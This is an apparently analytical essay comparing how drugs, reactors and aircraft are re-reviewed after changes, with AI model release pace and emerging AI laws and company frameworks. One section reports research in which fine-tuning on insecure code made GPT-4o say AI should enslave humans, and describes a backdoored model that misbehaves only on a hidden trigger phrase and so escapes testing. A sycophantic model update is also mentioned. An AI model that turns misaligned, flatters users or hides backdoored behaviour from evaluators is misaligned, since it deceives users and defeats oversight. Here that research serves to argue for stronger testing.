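OpenAI's main releases in 2026 came about 52 days apart. At that pace, a developer would release about six models during the FDA's ten-month standard review of one medicine, and about one during a two-month voucher review. It would release ten or eleven during an 18-month reactor review, and about 14 between two factory inspections two years apart.

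If a regulator reviewed AI models on the FDA's schedule and let developers release them during the review, each decision would concern a model about six releases behind the newest. Customers might already have stopped using it.

Even at this ratio, the regulator could keep up, because reviews can overlap. If a developer submits a model every 52 days and each review takes ten months, about six reviews will be open at any time. With enough staff, the regulator will finish one every 52 days. The FDA reviews many drug applications at once. If developers had to wait for approval, each model would reach the public ten months late, but new models could still come out every 52 days.

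If each release required a ten-month review, AI developers would probably save up their improvements and submit fewer, larger changes. OpenAI chose its pace under rules that did not require such a review. The regulator would then have fewer models to review, but more to examine in each. It could also exempt minor releases, much as the FDA lets companies make many changes to an approved drug without a full new application.

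The comparison also leaves out the years of drug trials before the ten-month review. FDA reviewers mostly check existing evidence, and they have a fairly settled idea of what evidence they need. An AI developer that had tested a model for a few weeks would give a reviewer much less to read, which might shorten the review. But the reviewer might also have to run tests that a drug company would have completed before applying, and the review could then take longer.

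### Delay and haste

Critics of slow review argue that it keeps useful products from people who need them. If a new drug would save 1,200 lives a year, each month of review leads to about 100 deaths that the drug would have prevented. But if the drug would kill people, delaying it prevents deaths, and the reviewer doesn't know in advance which kind of drug it is.

According to Executive Order 14300, the United States authorised 133 civilian reactors between 1954 and 1978 that were later completed. Only two of the reactors that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has authorised since then have entered commercial operation. The order blames the NRC for trying to protect Americans from the most remote risks and for charging applicants by the hour, which the order says encourages long reviews.

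The small number of new reactors is weaker evidence against slow reviews than it looks. The NRC reported in 2022 that it had completed reviews of applications for 14 new reactors since the mid-1990s. If only two of them have run commercially, something other than an unfinished review stopped most of the rest. For example, NuScale and a group of Utah utilities cancelled the company's first planned plant in November 2023, after the NRC had approved the design, because the expected price of its power had risen and too few buyers had signed up. Slow reviews may still have contributed by adding to costs or discouraging companies from applying, but a count of reactors can't separate those effects from the effects of cheap gas or expensive construction.

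Guerra and Khlaaf (2025) argue in *Fission for Algorithms* that AI companies' demand for electricity is pushing governments to rush nuclear licensing. They see licensing as a way to work out why a plant is safe and to compare designs, so producing the documents faster doesn't achieve the purpose of licensing. They also warn that promises of new reactor types by 2028 may put undue pressure on regulators to approve designs on unrealistic schedules. These arguments concern how harm could happen, and because TerraPower's reactor has yet to run, there is no operating record to show whether its shorter review missed anything.

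There is firmer evidence that the NRC has fewer experienced people to do faster work. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* reports unusually high staff losses and a White House budget proposal to cut nearly 200 more full-time posts. Bradley Crowell, an NRC commissioner, told Congress in May that the agency had lost its "most experienced folks" and would replace them with "interns and fellows". The article is mainly about a new rule that lets applicants reuse test data from federal reactor projects. Some critics feared the rule would lower safety standards. The NRC replied that it would still review every application independently, and added wording to make clear that the standards had not changed.

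A long review can still miss a fatal fault. Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX took five years. Boeing had added software that could push the aircraft's nose down because of one faulty sensor. It made that software more powerful during development, and key FAA staff did not fully understand the change. Two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people. Another year of review would have helped only if someone at the FAA had used it to examine that software.

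For medicines, there is some evidence that deadlines themselves do harm. Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, and two colleagues reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2008 that drugs approved in the last two months before an FDA deadline were more likely than others to leave the market later for safety reasons. FDA staff disputed the data. If the finding is right, the pressure to meet a deadline is more of a problem than the speed of the review, because drugs approved well before their deadlines did not show the same pattern.

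## How licensed products are changed without a new approval

A reactor may run for decades after its review, and in that time its owner will replace pumps, rewrite procedures and fit new instruments. If every change needed a new approval, the regulator would have little time for other work, and owners would put off useful repairs. Regulators avoid this through change control, a set of rules for which changes to an approved product need approval, which need only notice to the regulator, and which need only a record. In all three industries, the company usually classifies the change first.

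### Reactors

Under section 50.59 of the NRC's regulations (eCFR, *Changes, tests, and experiments*), American reactor owners compare each change with the plant's final safety analysis report. The report describes the plant, lists the accidents its designers considered and gives the calculated consequences of each.

A change to the technical specifications, the operating limits written into the licence, always needs a licence amendment. For other changes, the owner must answer eight questions. Would the change:

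- make an accident in the report more than minimally more frequent?
- make a malfunction of safety equipment more than minimally more likely?
- make the consequences of an accident more than minimally worse?
- make the consequences of a malfunction more than minimally worse?
- make possible a type of accident that the report does not cover?
- make possible a malfunction with a result that the report does not cover?
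- exceed or alter a design limit for a barrier that holds in radioactive material?
- depart from the calculation methods behind the safety analysis?

If the answer to any of them is yes, the owner needs an amendment before going ahead.

Suppose an owner wants to replace the motor on an emergency cooling pump. The old motor reaches full speed in 10 seconds and the new one takes 12. If the report assumes the pump has 15 seconds to reach full speed, its results still hold, and the owner can install the motor once its engineers have checked the other questions and written down their reasoning. If the new motor takes 18 seconds, the engineers must recalculate the consequences of the accident. If the calculated radiation dose to people nearby is more than minimally higher, the owner has to apply to the NRC for approval.

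The owner must keep the written evaluation and send the NRC a summary of its changes at least every 24 months. Under this rule alone, the agency might not learn of a change until almost two years after it was made.

The word "minimal" dates from a 1999 revision. Before that, owners needed approval for any change that raised an "unreviewed safety question". NRC (1999) describes a staff proposal to drop that term and allow minimal increases in risk. For the consequences of an accident, the staff defined "minimal" as 10% of the gap between the current calculated value and the regulatory guideline, with a lower ceiling for some accidents. Advisers whose comments the NRC published thought the staff had not justified the figure and wanted a fuller explanation of how to manage incremental changes.

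Under the 10% test, each change may use up a tenth of the remaining gap between the calculated dose and the guideline. If the guideline is 25 units and the calculated dose is 15, the first change may add one unit. The gap is then nine, so the next change may add 0.9. After seven such changes the dose is just over 20, and more than half of the original margin has gone. The lower ceiling might stop the series sooner, but the 10% test alone would not, because under section 50.59 the owner compares each change with a report that is treated as including the earlier ones.

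According to PolicyRisk's *NRC Issues New Risk-Informed Change Guide*, the NRC now accepts that the questions may not readily apply to newer plants whose licences rely more heavily on estimates of accident probabilities. Owners of these plants may need an exemption and a different test.

### Aircraft

The FAA classifies changes to an aircraft's design as minor or major. Under eCFR's *Changes to Type Certificates*, a minor change has no appreciable effect on weight, balance, structural strength, reliability, operational characteristics or anything else that affects whether the aircraft is fit to fly, and all other changes are major.

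The FAA explains that a manufacturer changing its own design must classify the change as major or minor. For a major change, it must supply data, show that the altered aircraft still meets the safety rules and obtain approval. Some companies can approve minor changes themselves, using a method the FAA has accepted, before sending the agency any data. The manufacturer's authorised employees may do much of the FAA's work on a major change, as they may in an original certification.

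The FAA separately decides whether a change is "significant". If it is, the manufacturer generally has to meet current safety rules for the areas the change affects. If not, the manufacturer may be able to use older rules. The agency must consider the change together with all relevant earlier changes, which makes it harder to avoid current rules by redesigning an aircraft in small steps. A change automatically counts as significant if it invalidates the assumptions behind the original certification, but this safeguard works only if somebody notices that an assumption has failed.

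### The 737 MAX

The FAA first certified the Boeing 737 in 1967 and approved the 737 MAX fifty years later as an amendment to the same certificate. The MAX had larger engines, mounted further forward, which tended to push its nose up in some steep manoeuvres. Boeing compensated with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which tilted the horizontal part of the tail to bring the nose down. Boeing wanted the MAX to handle like earlier 737s so that pilots could switch to it without expensive simulator training. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if that training was required.

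The first version of MCAS worked only in unusual high-speed manoeuvres. It activated when sensors detected both a steep angle between the wing and the oncoming air and a high g-force, and it could move the tail by at most 0.6 degrees. In 2016 test pilots found a similar handling problem at low speed. The tail has to move further at low speed to have the same effect, so Boeing raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. It also dropped the g-force condition, because a slow aircraft near a stall doesn't produce high g-forces. A single faulty angle sensor could now activate the system in ordinary flight, and could do so again after the pilot had corrected it.

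Boeing had rated an unwanted activation in normal flight as a "major" hazard, two steps below "catastrophic", and kept that rating for the enlarged system. This scale is separate from the FAA's classes of design change. The rating assumed that pilots would recognise and counter the problem within about four seconds. The House Transportation Committee's final report on the aircraft, published in September 2020, describes a 2012 simulator test in which a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to do so and called the result catastrophic.

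The FAA received only partial information about the change. The committee also found minutes of a 2013 Boeing meeting that recorded a concern that emphasising MCAS as a new function might lead to more certification work and training. The participants preferred to describe it to outsiders as an addition to an existing system. In 2020 the Department of Transportation's inspector general reported that FAA flight-test staff had known about the expansion in 2016, but that key certification engineers and the officials responsible for pilot training said they had not. In a January 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the training officials about MCAS. Those officials left the system out of their report on what pilots needed to learn.

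Boeing employees also assessed the safety of the change, because the FAA had delegated that assessment to them. A panel from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities concluded in October 2019 that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge independently whether Boeing's certification work was adequate. The panel recommended that regulators examine each change for its effect on the whole aircraft.

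The rule on minor and major changes did not apply to the expansion of MCAS, because Boeing made it before the FAA had certified the MAX. It was still a failure of change control. FAA staff had formed their view of MCAS from an earlier version. Boeing then made the system much more powerful and decided that its earlier hazard rating still applied. Delegation only partly explains the failure, since some FAA employees knew about the change. No one at the agency who had the full picture compared the final system with the one Boeing had first described.

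Congress responded in December 2020 with a law that requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information. As quoted by the FAA, the law's definition of that information includes a safety assessment of any system whose failure could be hazardous or catastrophic. This requirement would help with a future MCAS only if the manufacturer rated the severity of its failure correctly, or if someone at the FAA questioned the rating.

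### Medicines

The FDA uses finer divisions. eCFR's *Supplements and other changes to an approved NDA* (new drug application) sorts changes mainly by their potential to harm a drug's identity, strength, quality, purity or potency. Most of these changes concern how the company makes, packages or labels the drug.

| Potential for harm | What the company files | When it may sell the changed drug | Example |
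|---|---|---|---|
| Substantial | Request for approval | After the FDA approves | A different method of sterilisation |
| Moderate | 30-day notice | 30 days after the FDA receives the notice, unless the agency objects | A change to the container seal that does not affect quality |
| Moderate, in categories the FDA has chosen | Immediate notice | As soon as the FDA receives the notice | A stronger warning on the label |
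| Minimal | Entry in the next annual report | At once | Removing an ingredient that affects only the colour |

The company must assess the effects of a manufacturing change before selling the altered drug, even if it only has to mention the change in an annual report. During the 30-day wait, the FDA can stop the sale if information is missing or the change belongs in the top tier. If the FDA rejects a change after the altered drug is on the market, it can order the company to stop distributing the drug. These rules don't cover a new active ingredient, because it makes a different drug.

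The direction of a change can matter as much as its size. For example, a company with good evidence of a new side effect can usually add a warning the day it notifies the FDA, but it generally needs approval before weakening one. Waiting months for permission to warn patients would do more harm than an occasional unnecessary warning.

These tiers are based on a good deal of evidence. The FDA set up a task force to oversee data collection on how changes after approval affected drugs, and combined the results with its experience of reviewing thousands of requests. It could then ask for less paperwork for types of change that had seldom caused problems.

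A company can also get a type of change moved to a lower tier. It submits a protocol that lists the tests it will run and the results that will count as a pass. If the FDA approves the protocol, the company may only need to notify the agency of later changes that pass those tests.

### Medical AI devices

The FDA has extended this approach to AI. Software that reads scans or watches for signs of illness can count as a medical device, and its maker may want to retrain it as new data arrive. In December 2022 Congress allowed the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan together with the device. The maker can then make the changes described in the plan without seeking another approval. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) sets out what the agency expects in a plan, and the current version, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations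 for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), keeps the same three parts.

The description of modifications lists each planned change and how the device should perform afterwards. The maker also has to say how often it expects to update the device, whether software or a person will make the changes, and whether every copy will get the same changes or each will adapt to its own hospital. The FDA wants a short list of specific changes that the maker can test.

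The modification protocol explains how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, test it and deliver the update. It sets the pass marks in advance. The test data must be new to the model and should generally come from different hospitals than the training data.

Finally, an impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the tests will control the risks.

Under an approved plan, a maker might retrain its model on more scans of the same type from the same kind of patient to improve its accuracy. The maker might also add support for another manufacturer's scanner, or improve results for a group of patients it previously had too little data on. The FDA will consider plans in which software retrains the model automatically, though it advises makers to set firm limits on such updates.

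*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update of this kind to Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a scarring lung disease. The updated version had to meet the original's targets for detecting the disease and for correctly ruling it out in people who don't have it. The developers kept each patient's data in only one of the training, tuning and test sets, and checked that the new version was not meaningfully worse than the old one for particular groups of patients.

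A plan cannot change the purpose for which the FDA authorised the device, and it can seldom change which patients or conditions the device is for. If the maker departs from the protocol or the model misses a pass mark, the plan no longer covers a listed change, and the maker will probably need a new review. If the maker releases the change without one, the FDA can seek a court order or seize the devices. Altering the plan generally needs a review too. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* adds that a plan gives no general permission to replace the model.

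The scheme also guards against gradual drift. Makers bring most AI devices to the American market by showing that they are substantially equivalent to an earlier device. If that earlier device has a change plan, the comparison must use the version the FDA authorised before any changes under the plan. A later version can be used only once the FDA has cleared it in a new submission. A reactor owner, by contrast, may compare each change with a report that already includes the previous changes.

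Few makers of AI devices use predetermined change control plans, though the counts disagree. Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026), in *Use and public reporting of predetermined change control plans*, examined 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. They found plans for 43, or 5.4%, according to Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*. But Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, found 28 plans among 168 devices from 2024 alone, or 16.7%. The *2025 Year in Review* by Innolitics, a consultancy, counts 30 among 295 devices cleared in 2025. The counts for 2024 and 2025 add up to 58 plans, more than the 43 that Dabek and colleagues found across three years.

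Poor records may explain part of the difference. *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices* found 34 radiology devices with plans up to April 2026. For nine of them, the FDA's database did not match its summary of the device. The public summaries also gave no performance measure that would trigger retraining. Depending on the count, about 5% to 17% of newly authorised AI devices had a plan.

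The low uptake is surprising, because a plan could save a lot of time. Almarie and colleagues put the median review of an AI device in 2024 at 162 days. Dabek and colleagues suspect that unidentified barriers are limiting uptake. Makers may also not retrain often enough to need a plan. By June 2026 the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 AI devices, and *AEGIS* reports that makers generally lock their models after authorisation. The FDA's experience is therefore weak evidence of how well the scheme would work with daily changes.

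### A fine-tune under a tiered scheme

Suppose a regulator has approved a general-purpose chatbot model, and the developer then fine-tunes the model on 5,000 worked tax questions to make it better at accounting. A tiered scheme could deal with this change in an afternoon, but only if the regulator had settled several things when it approved the model.

The scheme needs a fixed baseline, which would consist of the approved checkpoint, its system prompt, the tools it could use and its test results. The developer would have to keep a working copy, because an inspector might later want to run a new test on both the old model and the new one.

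It also needs a list of permitted uses. Suppose the regulator approved the model for answering questions, drafting documents and writing code that a person checks before running it. That approval covers answering tax questions. Filing customers' tax returns without supervision would be a new use and would need its own approval, even if the weights were identical. The always-on agents that OpenAI added to its GPT-6 Astra documents in September 2026 would raise the same issue.

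Finally, the scheme needs a way to measure the effect of the change. The regulator might require 40 safety tests and sort changes by the worst result. If the developer can show that no result has worsened by more than half a percentage point, it only has to keep a record. If it can show only that no result has worsened by more than two points, it must give notice and wait a few days. Otherwise, it needs approval.

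One test might measure how often the model helps with harmful requests. The baseline helped with 100 out of 10,000, or 1%, and the fine-tuned model helps with 120, or 1.2%. The difference is 0.2 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.1 to just under 0.5. The developer can therefore rule out a worsening of more than half a point, and if the other 39 tests have similar results, it can record the change and release the model. With only 1,000 requests and the same percentages, the interval would run from about −0.7 to 1.1 and the developer would have to give notice, so the scheme rewards developers for testing more.

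The fixed baseline matters from the second fine-tune onward. Suppose the second fine-tune adds another 0.2 points, and the developer now runs this test with 40,000 requests per model to shrink the margin of error. The new model is 0.4 points worse than the approved baseline, and allowing for error, the true figure could be as high as about 0.55 points, so the developer must notify the regulator. If each model were compared only with its predecessor, this one would pass, and ten such steps would triple the original rate of 1% without any notice to the regulator.

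With 10,000 requests per test, even an unchanged model would fail to qualify for the lowest tier on any one test about 6% of the time. If the 40 tests are independent and have similar error rates, it would fail at least one about nine times in ten. Doubling the requests to 20,000 per test reduces the chance of failing at least one to about 4%. The developer then needs 800,000 responses from each new version, which takes a lot of computing but is feasible for software that can run many tests at once.

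### Where the comparison breaks down

The tiered scheme sorts changes by their measured effects and leaves most of the work to the company. Both features suit AI because they let a regulator ignore thousands of trivial checkpoints. The FDA's plans show that a regulator can approve retraining before it happens. These plans work because each device has a narrow job. A program that detects lung scarring can be wrong in a limited number of ways, and doctors can determine the right answer for each patient in the test set.

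A general-purpose model has no comparable list of possible mistakes, and training on one subject can change its behaviour on others. Betley and colleagues demonstrated this in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025) by fine-tuning GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which the assistant supplied insecure code without telling the user it was insecure. On a selected set of questions unrelated to programming, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, for instance claiming that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no such answers.

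In another version of the experiment, the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The assistant's code was the same as before, but the fine-tuned model did not become broadly misaligned. A change plan that permitted "further training on programming examples" would have covered both datasets, and the developer couldn't have told from that description which one was dangerous.

Testing the finished model is therefore essential, but it may not be enough. Betley and colleagues also trained a model that misbehaved only when a particular phrase appeared in the request. An evaluator who didn't know the phrase could run all 800,000 requests and see nothing wrong. Testing can also miss unintended faults simply because nobody has written the relevant test. OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update might well have qualified for the lowest tier for that reason.

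The nuclear questions are the hardest to apply to AI models. A reactor owner has to ask whether a change makes a new type of accident possible. Engineers can often answer by tracing, for example, what a pump connects to and what depends on it. A fine-tune may adjust billions of weights that have no separate functions to trace in the same way. An honest developer would often have to answer that it did not know, and under a strict reading every fine-tune would then need approval.

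Another difficulty is that making a chatbot better at chemistry or at finding flaws in software may also make it more dangerous. The FDA's plans are for changes that maintain or improve a device's safety or effectiveness, and a more accurate scan reader is almost always welcome. A scheme for general-purpose models would need upper limits on some abilities as well as minimum standards for safety, and a fine-tune could exceed an upper limit even if it worked exactly as the developer intended.

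AI regulators also lack the evidence that the FDA had when it set its tiers. The half-point limit in the example is arbitrary, much as the NRC's 10% seemed to its advisers. Developers could help improve the limit by reporting which kinds of change had unexpected effects in their many small training experiments. A regulator might begin by requiring notice of most fine-tunes, then relax the rule for kinds that proved harmless. Specialised products are a sensible place to start. Cursor's coding model, for example, has a narrower job than a general chatbot, so a plan could specify its data, tests and limits in some detail.

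Until such evidence exists, the choice of tests matters more than the number of tiers. A developer that picks its own tests, runs them and decides which tier applies is in much the same position as Boeing was with MCAS. An outside reviewer with access to the baseline and the new model could at least try a test the developer had not thought of. The FDA's rule on warnings suggests an exception for urgent repairs. If a released model proves harmful, the developer should be able to restore the approved baseline at once and notify the regulator the same day.

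## When AI laws and company policies call for a review

Neither the European Union nor any American state requires official approval before a developer releases a general-purpose AI model. In most cases, the developer reviews its own model, reports the results and then releases the model. The rules differ mainly in which events trigger a review and how soon the developer must repeat it.

### The European Union

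The EU AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model poses this risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Most of the detail on these duties is in a Code of Practice that the European Commission published in July 2025. Developers can sign the Code to show that they comply with the Act, and Anthropic and OpenAI have both signed it.

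Under the Code, a developer must carry out a full risk assessment before putting a model on the European market. It then writes a model report for the Commission's AI Office, justifying its conclusion that the risks are acceptable. Outside evaluators normally have to take part in the assessment, unless the model is much like one already assessed or the developer has searched for a qualified evaluator and found none. The developer doesn't have to wait for the AI Office to agree with its assessment before releasing the model.

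After release, the developer must update the report if it has good reason to think that the justification no longer holds. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its European and Californian duties, gives three examples: further training that materially changes what the model can do, a new use or integration that raises the risk, and a serious incident. If the developer makes such a change deliberately, the Code requires it to complete the new assessment before offering the changed model.

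The Code also sets a six-month interval for a developer's most capable models. OpenAI will check every six months whether each of these needs a new report. It won't consider an update necessary if the model's abilities have not materially changed, if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the Code, or if OpenAI plans to release a more capable model in less than a month.

This six-month interval would rarely matter at OpenAI's 2026 pace of one main release every 52 days. Three newer models would usually be out before a model was six months old, and the older model might no longer be among the most capable. Even if it still were, more than half of randomly timed checks would fall within a month of the next release. The six-month rule is more useful for a model that stays at the top of a company's range for a long time.

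The Commission's guidelines also define what counts as a new model. If a developer changes a model after the main pretraining run, including by fine-tuning it, the result still counts as the same model. Another company that modifies the model takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 6 × 10²⁵ operations, that threshold is 2 × 10²⁵, a very large amount for fine-tuning.

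This test is easy to apply but is a poor measure of danger. Betley and colleagues made GPT-4o broadly misaligned with only 6,000 examples. An outside company could do the same and use only a tiny fraction of the threshold, which is a third of the model's original training compute. If the original developer did it, the other test would apply, and the developer would have to notice that its earlier justification no longer held.

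### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's figure. It places the most duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, roughly the risk of an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage.

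The law doesn't define "substantially modified". A developer that replaces its model every night therefore has to decide which night's version needs a report.

SB 53 also covers internal use, which most release rules do not. A large developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. The summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer gives the office in writing. Anthropic used Mythos Preview internally for six weeks before releasing it, so on a quarterly schedule the state might have received the first summary covering that model after the release.

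In 2026 the legislature passed two further bills, both about AI assessors and auditors. Chris Lehane of OpenAI, which supported both bills, described them that September in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026), while they were awaiting the governor's decision. According to Lehane, SB 813 would set up a process for designating independent organisations qualified to assess AI risks, and AB 1405 would require AI auditors to register and meet standards of independence. As Lehane describes them, neither bill sets a date by which a developer must undergo an audit.

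New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The state legislature amended it to follow California's law closely, so the main trigger for a review is again the release of a new or substantially modified model. Illinois's SB 315 goes further by requiring annual outside audits from 2028. A developer working at OpenAI's pace would release about seven models between audits. An auditor could hardly study all seven in depth, but could check whether the developer had run the tests it promised for each.

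Deadlines for reporting incidents are much shorter. California allows 15 days for most critical safety incidents and 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York allows 72 hours. The EU's Code allows between two and 15 days, depending on the harm. Each deadline starts only after the developer has learned of the incident or concluded that one occurred.

### Government testing before release

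The United States has no federal law of this kind. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department office, tests models before release under voluntary agreements with major developers. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) says CAISI focuses on national security risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons.

President Trump added another voluntary route to review in an executive order on June 2, 2026. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* explains that agencies must develop classified tests of models' cyber abilities and decide what result makes a model a "covered frontier model". A developer may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with trusted partners. The order expressly creates no mandatory licence or clearance. According to legal commentary on Mondaq, an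 earlier plan would have allowed 90 days.

Thirty days is more than half of OpenAI's average interval between main releases. The public may wait longer than that, because general release usually comes after the partners have had access, as Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* points out. Some of the government's testing could overlap with the developer's own, which would reduce the delay.

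Agencies had until August 1 to design the scheme, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, says the administration reportedly finished it in early August but declined to publish it.

The executive summary of *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), makes the much stronger claim that the administration is "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria".

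The part about criteria is well supported, since the tests are classified and the scheme is unpublished. The part about preventing releases is not well supported, because ARI's summary names no model, developer or date, and the June order gives officials no power to stop a release. Officials might not need that power, since the commentary on Mondaq suggests that the review may be nearly mandatory in practice, because a developer that refuses risks national security scrutiny and reputational damage. If a company held back a model after a private request, outsiders would see only a later release date.

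ARI may therefore be right, but its claim is unconfirmed. Confirming it would take several cases in which officials got a developer to delay a model that was ready. It would also matter whether officials had blocked the model or the developer had agreed to the 30 days.

### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarises part of the accord's message to the companies as "police yourselves".

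Business Standard's *US AI accord* sets out the Accord's four layers. The company monitors its models' abilities and alignment during training and deployment. An internal team checks that the monitoring works, and an outside auditor or evaluator checks it again. An independent committee of the board receives both sets of findings and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

Monitoring during training could catch problems earlier than a review at release. But the Accord appoints no common auditor and prescribes no single testing method, so companies have a lot of freedom in arranging the outside check. One company might hire an auditor for a few weeks, while another might admit an embedded evaluator. The Accord also gives no official the power to make a company stop if the auditor finds a serious fault.

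### Bills in Congress

Congress had passed no binding rules for frontier models by the start of December 2026. The most detailed proposal began in June as the Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), it would have required developers with more than $500 million in revenue to hire licensed auditors every six months and give them full access to records, staff and systems. Developers would also have had to disclose their risk assessments before releasing a new model. These requirements would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them.

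The sponsors then split the draft into separate bills. The safety rules became the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced on July 23. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), companies that had spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years and had revenue above $50 million would undergo an independent audit once a year. Those that had spent at least $10 billion and had revenue above $5 billion would also have to retain a licensed "independent verification organization", which would assess them continuously and could see unredacted records at any time.

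The bill would require developers of all sizes to publish a report before or when they release a new or substantially modified frontier model. It gives officials 180 days to write criteria for a substantial modification, which California left undefined.

If a verification organisation decided that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, the bill would also give it 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final order up to 90, and the Secretary could renew a final order only after making a new finding. Seventy-two hours is short for a regulator, but a developer working at Cursor's fastest pace could replace its model 14 times in that period. OpenAI aims to pause suspicious work within about an hour of an alert, so an order would mainly be useful if a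 company's own system had failed or the company had refused to act.

The bill's prospects are uncertain. According to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026), Obernolte hoped in September for a committee hearing in November and thought a combined package might get a floor vote in December. On November 19, Trahan released a summary of a revised version that would let stricter state laws survive. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported ten days later that the full text was still unavailable. In January, Democrats will take over the committee that holds the bill, according to Keith's *Energy and Commerce Committee Faces New Direction After Midterm Elections* (2026). Bills lapse when a Congress ends, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce this one if it has not passed by then.

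### Company schedules

The Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's own safety rules, commits the company to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers the company's models together, so its timing doesn't depend on a release. At Anthropic's pace in 2026, two or three main releases might fall between reports published six months apart.

OpenAI's framework ties most reviews to changes in a model or its use. The company may also run lighter tests when it updates a model or suspects that the risks have changed, but it doesn't commit to doing so every time. It reviews the framework itself at least every 12 months. If a model's risks exceed what OpenAI considers acceptable, the company won't deploy it without further safeguards.

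The framework mainly covers models that OpenAI has released and applies to internal use only in some cases, where a model might get round the company's oversight. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI added a compulsory alignment evaluation before wider internal use, according to Lehane. Some work inside OpenAI therefore had to wait for a test, as some work at Anthropic did during the 24-hour review of Mythos Preview.

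| Rule | What triggers a review | Who does it | Interval | Must the developer wait? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Release in the EU, or a change or incident that undermines the last assessment | Developer, usually with outside evaluators | Six months for the most capable models, with exceptions | Until it finishes its own assessment |
| California SB 53 | Release of a new or substantially modified model | Developer | Internal-use summaries every three months or on another reasonable schedule | Until it publishes its report |
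| New York RAISE Act, from 2027 | Release of a new or substantially modified model | Developer | Yearly review of its safety framework | Until it publishes its report |
| Illinois SB 315, audit rule | The calendar | Outside auditor | Yearly from 2028 | No |
| June 2026 executive order (voluntary) | A model that reaches a classified threshold | Federal agencies | Once per model, before release | Up to 30 days, if it takes part |
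| White House Accord (voluntary) | Training and deployment | Internal team, outside auditor and board committee | Continuous monitoring, with no reported audit interval | No |
| Great American AI Act (June draft) | Release of a new model, and the calendar | Developer and licensed auditor | Audit every six months | Until it publishes its assessment |
| FRONTIER Act (July version) | Release of a new or substantially modified model, and the calendar | Developer, auditor and, for the biggest, a verification organisation | Yearly audit, plus continuous assessment of the biggest | Until it publishes its report, or while an emergency order lasts |
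| Anthropic's Risk Reports | The calendar | Anthropic | Three to six months | No |
| OpenAI's framework | Release, a material change in the model or its use, or a serious incident | OpenAI, sometimes with outside experts | Six months for model reports, 12 for the framework | Until it judges the risks acceptable |

Many of these triggers depend on whether a model is new or a change is substantial, and the developer usually makes that judgement first.

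### Regulating the developer

A law could avoid that question by regulating the company. Dean Ball, a policy analyst who later joined the White House science office, and Ketan Ramakrishnan, a legal scholar, argue for this in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. They propose that the law apply to a developer based on something like its annual spending on AI research, and give $1 billion a year as an example of a threshold.

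They consider training compute a poor guide to which models are dangerous. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-mini, a small reasoning model that beat many larger ones at mathematics and coding. Its training almost certainly used fewer than the 10²⁶ operations that would have triggered SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed later that month. Compute is also getting harder to count. Regulators have to decide whether to include the work lost when a training run fails and restarts from an earlier checkpoint, and how much of a model's ordinary use counts as training if it keeps learning from its customers, as Cursor's does.

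Some risks also come from outside any single model. A spy might steal a valuable algorithm, or an employee might sabotage a safety system. A developer might have one model that carries out long tasks very well but knows nothing dangerous about biology, and a weaker model that has that knowledge. The two could be dangerous together even if each passed its own review.

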